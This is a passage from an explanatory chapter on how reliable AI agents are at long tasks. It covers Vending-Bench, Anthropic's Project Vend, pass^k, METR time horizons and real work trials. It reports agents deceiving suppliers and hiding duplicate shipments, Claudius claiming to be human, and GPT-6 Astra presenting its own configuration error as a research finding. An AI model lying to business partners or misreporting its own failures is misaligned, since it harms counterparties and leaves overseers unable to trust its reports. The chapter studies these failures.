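A high balance also doesn't mean that an employer would approve of how the agent earned it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes agents that lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments, so better notes made it more consistent at doing something wrong. Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score did not require deception.

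### The shop in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic also tried the idea with real goods and customers. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. During the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed for a time to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

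*Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, in The Decoder, reports that the shop became profitable in its second phase, with stronger models and better tools. Customers could still manipulate it, and it ran into legal problems. Because the model and the tools both changed, the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed.

The shop was harder than the simulation in that Anthropic's employees argued, joked and looked for weaknesses, while simulated customers in the original Vending-Bench respond to prices and the weather. It was easier in that people were nearby to notice when something had gone wrong. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, says agents could pay the company's staff to help with orders and restocking.

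### Succeeding every time

An employer usually cares whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. A common measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has a success rate of p, this is p^k, as for a series of faultless steps, so 90% per attempt gives about 43% for eight attempts. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 99.999999% for the same numbers. Pass@k suits problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise, because a person can discard the failures. For an agent that issues refunds or sends emails, pass^k is the right measure, since each failure has consequences.

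High success rates in games shrink in the same way. In *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI reports that the best models now win over 90% of runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at its base difficulty.

To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, researchers count the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded and divide by the number of all groups of k:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

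In the original Vending-Bench, Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and o3-mini in four of five. The estimated chance that two runs would both increase net worth (k = 2) is 3/10 for Sonnet and 6/10 for o3-mini. Sonnet's average net worth was more than twice as high, but an owner who mainly wanted to avoid a loss might have preferred o3-mini. Five runs per model are too few to be sure that o3-mini is more consistent.

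### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability on software tasks as a "time horizon". The earlier chapters on games used "horizon" to mean the number of dependent steps, but METR's horizon is a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

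GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. For o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Under the constant-failure formula, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been

137 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 44 minutes.

The measured value is much shorter, which makes sense if some short tasks are hard for GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to their length.

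Time horizons have since grown a great deal, and the estimates have become more uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

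If a working week is 40 hours and the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for o3 and GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now about seven to nine hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much an agent can do without review. An agent still fails one in five tasks at its 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short.

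METR's results also show how misleading the independence assumption in pass^k can be. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks. Its average success rate is then 50%, and if it had that chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4%. Its actual pass^8 would be about 33%, because it always succeeds at a third of the tasks. An employer could make good use of such an agent after learning which tasks to give it.

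The word "always" may be an overstatement here. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

Difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also makes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes rather imprecise, because if tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard, a small change in a model's success rate can move the horizon a long way.

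METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, too. They are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored by automatic checks.

### Do game scores predict other abilities?

One way to test whether games and work draw on the same ability is to see whether the same models do well at both. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares results on video games with results on widely used benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation. The researchers rank n models on each test and take the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

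ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, correlated strongly with mathematics and programming. Ace Attorney, a courtroom story game, correlated strongly with a language test. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), which uses 20 benchmarks, also reports the link between Sokoban and mathematics and programming.

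These correlations provide little evidence about consistency. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so most pairs of tests would correlate even if they had nothing specific in common. Most of the benchmarks consist of separate questions, which don't require a model to sustain its performance for long. *lmgame-Bench* also leaves *Super Mario Bros.* out of the analysis because its results vary so much, but an employer would want to know about large variance between runs. The modular-harness study found that even carefully written prompts could shift results by more than one standard deviation.

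Training experiments can test the connection more directly, since they change one ability and measure another. *lmgame-Bench* reports that reinforcement learning on a single game improved a model's results on unseen games and on planning tasks outside the collection. This suggests that some of what a model learns from a game is general. However, those planning tasks are very different from running a business for a year, and skill doesn't always carry over even between board games, as the large gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's chess and its Go shows.

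Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work. In the simulated vending business, however, Astra earned almost three times as much as Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422. The large difference in their vending results did not appear in Epoch's tasks, but one pair of models can't settle how the two tests are related in general.

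A better study would repeatedly run many models of similar general ability and check whether those with steadier results in games also have steadier results at work. Choosing models of similar ability would remove most of the effect of newer models being better at everything.

### Long work done well

Language models have meanwhile completed some very long jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude converted Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so Claude averaged about 34 lines a minute, day and night, far more than one person could read carefully.

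The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader measure. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. At the same setting, Fable 5.2 still outputs an illegal chess move about once in 56 tries.

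Someone who judged the model by its chess would not have predicted its freelance results or anything like the Bun port. But producing acceptable work on 41.3% of freelance projects is not yet dependable. If the outcomes were independent, a client who sent the model three projects would get acceptable results on all three only 7% of the time.

### Why software is forgiving

The Bun port was probably possible because programming keeps much of the state outside the model. The files contain the current program, so the model doesn't need to remember what it wrote last week. The compiler, which translates the code, rejects many kinds of mistakes, and tests reveal others. Version control stores earlier versions, so the model can undo a bad change. In a port, the old program also shows what the new one should do.

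The benefit can be very large. Suppose that a model makes an error on 1% of its steps, and that automatic checks catch a share c of the errors, which the model then repairs. The number of steps it can take with a 50% chance of leaving no error behind is about

ln(2) / (0.01 × (1 − c)).

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and any uncorrected error ruins the task, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without checks. If checks catch 95% of errors in time to correct them, that length rises to about 1,390 steps, and at 99% it rises to about 6,930. A chess player can't take back a legal blunder. A program can also be useful with some errors still in it, and its developers can fix them later.

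The original Vending-Bench shows that storing the state is only part of the explanation. Its agents could look up their stock and balance at any time and had plenty of space for notes, but they still failed because they didn't check at the right moment or didn't believe what they found. In programming, a failing test usually identifies the problem and keeps failing until the model deals with it. The table compares the supports that different kinds of work provide.

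| Task | Record of the current state | Automatic check | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program | source files | compiler, tests, old program | version control |
| Chess with the board in the prompt | exact position | legality of the move | not possible |
| Vending-Bench | stock and balance, on request | errors from failed actions | money spent is usually gone |
| A research experiment | files and results | few checks on the interpretation | repeat it, if someone notices |

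Other explanations also fit the Bun port. AI companies train their models heavily on programming, and probably much less on chess, so the model may be better at each step of a port than at each chess move. The supervising engineer may also have prevented mistakes that no test would have caught. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same model several smaller ports, with and without the tests and with and without access to earlier versions of the code, and grade all the results with a hidden set of tests. If removing the tests hurt the results much more than removing the earlier versions, feedback would matter more than the ability to undo.

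### Where work lacks these supports

Hong and colleagues report an error that nothing outside the model flagged. In a pilot experiment at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The program ran, the data were real and the report was readable, so no ordinary software test would have failed. As in the false crisis in the vending business, the model mistook a problem in its own setup for a fact about the world.

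All the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples to copy. Hong and colleagues say that a human employee would have had to revise or redo every task. Newer models also fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the company's standard for employees.

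Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so the researchers removed the task from the test and partly automated it. Anyone can see within seconds whether such a chart is right, so the task is safe to delegate even to a model that sometimes fails.

Starting a business gives much slower feedback. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help.

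| Model | Average result per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | 1 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing came first because it spent the least. New businesses run by people also tend to lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence of incompetence. The agents had to decide how much to spend on advertising before they could know whether anyone wanted the product, and they made few sales to learn from in 77 hours. Even a model that kept excellent records would have had almost no evidence to check its plan against.
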